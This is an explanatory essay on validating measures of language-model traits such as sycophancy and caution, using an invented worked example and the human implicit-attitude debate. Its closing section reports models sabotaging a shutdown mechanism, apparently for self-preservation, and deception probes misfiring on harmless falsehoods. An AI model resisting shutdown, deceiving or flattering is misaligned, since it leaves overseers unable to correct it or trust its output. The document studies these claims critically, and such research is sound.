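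Rankings within a model family are usually safer because its models are more likely to share a bias. Between families, the researcher can calculate how large a difference in bias would reverse the order. If two models score 2.6 and 3.9 on a questionnaire, their order holds unless the test favors the second by at least 1.3 points. Differences that large are possible. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a study of three language models in which the tendency to agree reached 1.5 points on a Big Five questionnaire. Without reverse items or another check on that tendency, a gap of 1.3 points would not show which model has more of the trait.

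## What to conclude when the measures disagree

A weak correlation between two measures of sycophancy could mean that one of them is noisy, that the cases hardly differ in sycophancy, that the model's self-reports don't match its behavior, or that sycophancy isn't a single property. Each of these possibilities produces a different pattern in the matrix. The table lists the possibilities in the order a researcher should check them.

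| Possible cause | Pattern in the matrix | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Too little trait variance | Scores barely spread, and every correlation for the trait is low | Add cases built to differ in the trait |
| Low reliability | One measure correlates weakly with everything, including its own repeats | Add scenarios or items |
| Mismatched specificity or context | Reliable measures agree only when they cover the same situations | Rewrite one measure to cover the other's situations |
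| Method variance | Different traits correlate strongly within one method | Balance the items or change the judge |
| A measure that changes the state | Correlations depend on which measure comes first | Repeat each measure without the others |
| A probe that reads something else | The probe follows another trait's behavior more than its own | Edit texts so that only the suspected nuisance changes |
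| A real split between what a model says and does | Self-reports agree with each other, and behavior agrees with the probe, but the two groups are unrelated | Train the behavior to change and see whether the self-reports follow |
| No such construct | Reliable measures of the trait don't agree in any combination | Divide the trait into narrower ones and repeat with new cases |

Low trait variance and low reliability come first because either can reduce correlations anywhere and hide the other causes. A real split and a missing construct come last because researchers infer them by ruling out the other explanations, so these conclusions are only as convincing as the earlier checks. Several causes can operate at once, so the remaining checks are still needed after one cause is found.

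### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher fine-tunes 150 copies of one model to flatter and to add warnings. The strength of each kind of training varies from copy to copy, and the two strengths are unrelated. The researcher then measures sycophancy (S, here meaning excessive praise) and caution (C) in each copy. Reliabilities are in parentheses and same-trait correlations are in bold.

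| | S behavior | C behavior | S self-report | C self-report | S probe | C probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S behavior | (0.50) | | | | | |
| C behavior | 0.03 | (0.80) | | | | |
| S self-report | **0.04** | 0.05 | (0.85) | | | |
| C self-report | 0.01 | **0.34** | 0.51 | (0.85) | | |
| S probe | **0.21** | 0.33 | **0.04** | 0.14 | (0.85) | |
| C probe | 0.02 | **0.54** | 0.03 | **0.23** | 0.22 | (0.85) |

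The three sycophancy measures hardly agree. The share of test replies that flatter ranges from 3% to 58% across the copies, so too little trait variance can't explain the disagreement.

Low reliability is part of the reason the measures disagree. The flattery test has only ten scenarios, and using 40 raises its reliability from 0.50 to 0.80. Its correlation with the probe then rises from 0.21 to 0.27, but its correlation with self-report rises only from 0.04 to 0.05.

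The questionnaire covers flattery in general, while the test consists of users sharing their essays. Rewriting the items to be about feedback on writing raises the correlation between self-report and behavior to only 0.07, so this difference in specificity was not the main reason the measures disagreed either.

Self-reported sycophancy and caution correlate at 0.51, although the two behaviors are unrelated (0.03). This suggests method variance, and all the items were in fact forward-keyed. With balanced items, the correlation between the two self-reports falls to 0.11. For caution, the correlation between self-report and behavior rises from 0.34 to 0.46. For sycophancy, it rises only to 0.09.

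The questionnaire came first in every conversation, so it could have changed the behavior that followed. To check, the researcher repeats the flattery test without it. The new scores correlate at 0.80 with the old ones, as high as the test's reliability allows, so the questionnaire didn't change how the copies ranked.

The probe has a serious fault, because it correlates more strongly with cautious behavior (0.33) than with flattery (0.27). Cautious replies tend to be longer, and when the researcher lengthens replies without adding praise, the probe's reading rises by 0.6 of the usual gap between its readings for flattering and unflattering texts. A new probe, trained on texts in which length and flattery are unrelated, correlates 0.54 with flattery (95% interval 0.42 to 0.64).

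Self-reported sycophancy still correlates only 0.09 with behavior (−0.07 to 0.25) and 0.06 with the new probe. The most likely remaining explanation is that training changed how much the copies flatter, and the probe readings with it, but hardly changed how the copies describe themselves. The questionnaire format isn't the cause, since it works reasonably well for caution.

The researcher should check whether the self-reports predict anything else, such as how the copies answer when a user asks if their praise is sincere. If so, the self-reports measure how the model describes itself, which should have its own row in the matrix. The result also applies only to flattery that came from fine-tuning. Self-reports might be better or worse at tracking differences between released models.

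### What a failed prediction counts against

Lin describes simulations of the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give a "learner" electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, and many quit before the learner showed distress. This result would count against a theory that predicts agreeable models will obey instructions to hurt someone.

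Cronbach and Meehl held that such a failure could lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. Perhaps the prompt didn't make the models agreeable. Perhaps agreeableness includes kindness to the learner, in which case the theory was wrong. Or perhaps the models recognized a famous experiment. Researchers may choose which explanation to pursue. But if they revise the theory, for example by splitting one trait into two, Cronbach and Meehl required them to test the revision on new data, because it might fit only the peculiarities of the old sample. They were stricter about practical use, holding that people should not rely on a published test that has failed a proper investigation until someone resolves the conflict.

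This view allows a construct to change as evidence accumulates. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued for a simpler standard, that a test is valid if the attribute exists and causes the scores. On this realist view, correlations are only evidence of validity, which depends on what produces the scores. The most important fact in the worked example would be that the training changed flattery and the probe readings but not the self-reports. If sycophancy doesn't exist as an attribute, no test of it can be valid, even if the correlations in the matrix fit the expected pattern.

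The realist view is demanding because nobody can directly change a model's sycophancy without changing anything else. But it explains why a researcher can't make a measure valid by renaming whatever it correlates with.

Both positions are usually applied to constructs that cause their indicators. A formative construct, such as the Apgar score or a combined score for flattery and false agreement, is instead made up of its indicators, which need not correlate. But low correlations can't show that a construct is formative, because poor measures of an ordinary trait also correlate weakly, so the researcher has to choose the definition before seeing the data. Some methodologists reject formative measurement altogether, arguing that its account of how measures and constructs cause each other is indefensible.

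Even if one accepts formative constructs as a way to combine different behaviors, they don't help with combining different methods. A probe reading and a questionnaire score are supposed to measure the same thing, so when they disagree, their sum is hard to interpret.

One pragmatic option is to keep whichever measure predicts the outcome of interest, though the best measure may depend on the outcome. Someone choosing a model to comment on students' essays, for example, can use the flattery test and ignore the questionnaire. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* tested four measures of people's automatic associations against 250 outcomes in ten domains. One measure showed predictive validity almost twice as often as the next best, and no two measures led to the same conclusion in more than 75% of the analyses. With language models, it is also risky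 to rely on a measure without knowing why it predicts an outcome, because it may stop working after the next round of training.

### The dispute over implicit attitudes

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar disagreement between measures in people. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and sorting faster when two categories are paired is supposed to reveal a stronger association between them. Scores on the test often correlate weakly with what people say about their attitudes. Some psychologists conclude that the test has discovered a second, implicit kind of attitude, while others conclude that it is a poor test.

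Some evidence suggests that implicit and explicit attitudes are distinct. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* measured up to seven attitudes in 287 people by self-report and by the test. Once method variance was separated out, a model with two related factors for each attitude, one implicit and one explicit, fit better than a model with one factor per attitude. *What moderates implicit explicit consistency* describes a reaction-time measure of racial attitudes that was unrelated to a questionnaire on racism. Both predicted judgments and behavior related to race, so neither was pure noise.

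Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues for measurement error. If implicit attitudes are distinct, two indirect measures should agree with each other more than either agrees with self-ratings. These correlations show the opposite for race and political orientation, where the Implicit Association Test (IAT) agrees best with self-ratings:

| Attitude | Self-rating with IAT | Self-rating with priming task | IAT with priming task |
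|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Political orientation | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

This applies Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to a claim that there are two constructs. It isn't decisive, because a very noisy priming task would correlate weakly with everything.

In March 2026, researchers with opposing views jointly published *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, a study of 2,114 White Americans. Self-reports explained about 45% of the variance in discriminatory behavior on laboratory tasks, and indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond that. The researchers accept that the results support both optimistic and pessimistic readings.

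Statistical models haven't settled how much implicit and explicit attitudes differ. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) reports that the study's model put the correlation between them at 0.41. That model assumed that two nearly identical versions of the Implicit Association Test shared no method variance. Assuming instead that the standard test and another indirect measure were equally valid gave 0.74, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.92. This interval excludes 1, so the two kinds of attitude might still differ somewhat. Testing more people would narrow the intervals but would not show which assumption is right.

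Psychologists' experience with implicit measures is a reason not to assume that the less direct measure is the truer one. According to *Increasing the Validity of Implicit Measures* (2024), researchers introduced these measures to explain gaps between people's stated attitudes and their behavior, but they add little predictive power beyond self-reports. Corneille and Gawronski conclude in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* that self-reports are most often the better option. Probes have a similar appeal because they seem to bypass what a model says. When a probe and a questionnaire disagree, a researcher should therefore conclude that the model has a hidden trait only if the probe predicts behavior better.

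But the human result may not carry over to language models. Lin cites a study that adapted the Implicit Association Test to language models, using 5,000 neutral words. Scores on the adapted test correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. Both measures concern positive and negative wording, so their similar methods may explain some of this agreement.

### When agreement is the mistake

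Measures can also agree for the wrong reasons. Schimmack gives the example of a study of 11,284 people in which self-reported weight correlated 0.98 with weight on a scale. This agreement is hard to dismiss because nothing people say can influence a scale. Measures of language models are rarely this independent.

Models have often seen the questionnaires before. Lin notes that items from a standard Big Five questionnaire appear word for word in text collected from the web, so answers may reflect memorized associations between items. Two questionnaires could then agree because the model was trained on text about both. Lin reports that the apparent structure can disappear when the wording is unfamiliar, so researchers can test for this by writing new items and checking whether the questionnaires still agree. Within one conversation, a model also tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers,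 even if the first answer depended on a superficial feature of the prompt.

A behavioral test and a probe can agree because both relied on the same judge. In the worked example, the correlation of 0.54 is suspect if the same judge labeled the probe's training texts and graded the flattery test. If people regrade the test and the correlation falls only to 0.50, the judge was responsible for little of the agreement. If it falls to 0.15, the probe had mostly learned the judge's mistakes.

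Training a probe on a model's reports also makes it agree with them, as with the wellbeing probe that researchers trained on models' choices between conversations. Such a probe needs testing against something not used to train it. A general factor can also make measures agree.

A fixed bias can even look like an ability. Lin describes a test of whether models can detect a social blunder, on which Llama 2 70B beat both people and GPT-4. The model tended to answer that characters didn't know things, which happened to be the right answer. When researchers added stories in which the character probably did know, the model's answers didn't change accordingly.

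### Claims about deceptive and self-preserving models

These problems matter most when researchers describe a model as deceptive or as trying to preserve itself. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a position paper at ICML 2026, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many such descriptions go beyond the data. They don't reject human-like terms, but want the evidence to match the claim. They distinguish three kinds:

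- Behavioral evidence shows how often a model does something in a stated setting.
- Functional evidence shows that the behavior has a harmful effect across realistic settings, for example that it actually misleads people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens, by intervening and testing other explanations.

A study can have one kind of evidence without the others. The mistake Gupta and colleagues describe most often is reporting behavioral evidence with words such as "intent", which imply a cause. In one study, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

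Their own experiments illustrate several steps of the diagnostic order. They rescored identical replies from models with emergent misalignment and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether borderline scores counted. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual material. Of its coherent replies, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on toilet-related content. Researchers who find a rate of 6% after harmful training therefore need to compare it with the rate in a model trained on harmless material before they attribute the result to a misaligned persona.

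Gupta and colleagues also tested two existing deception probes on falsehoods that deceived nobody, such as when the model was sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or recited an actor's line. The probes often flagged these replies as deceptive, which is a failure of discriminant validity. They apparently detect falsehood or the style of a deceptive scene, so a high reading is poor evidence of intent to deceive.

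Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, since calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They argue that behavioral evidence alone can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A developer who sees a model disable its shutdown mechanism should act on that, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, since clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do little if the model had a goal of staying on.
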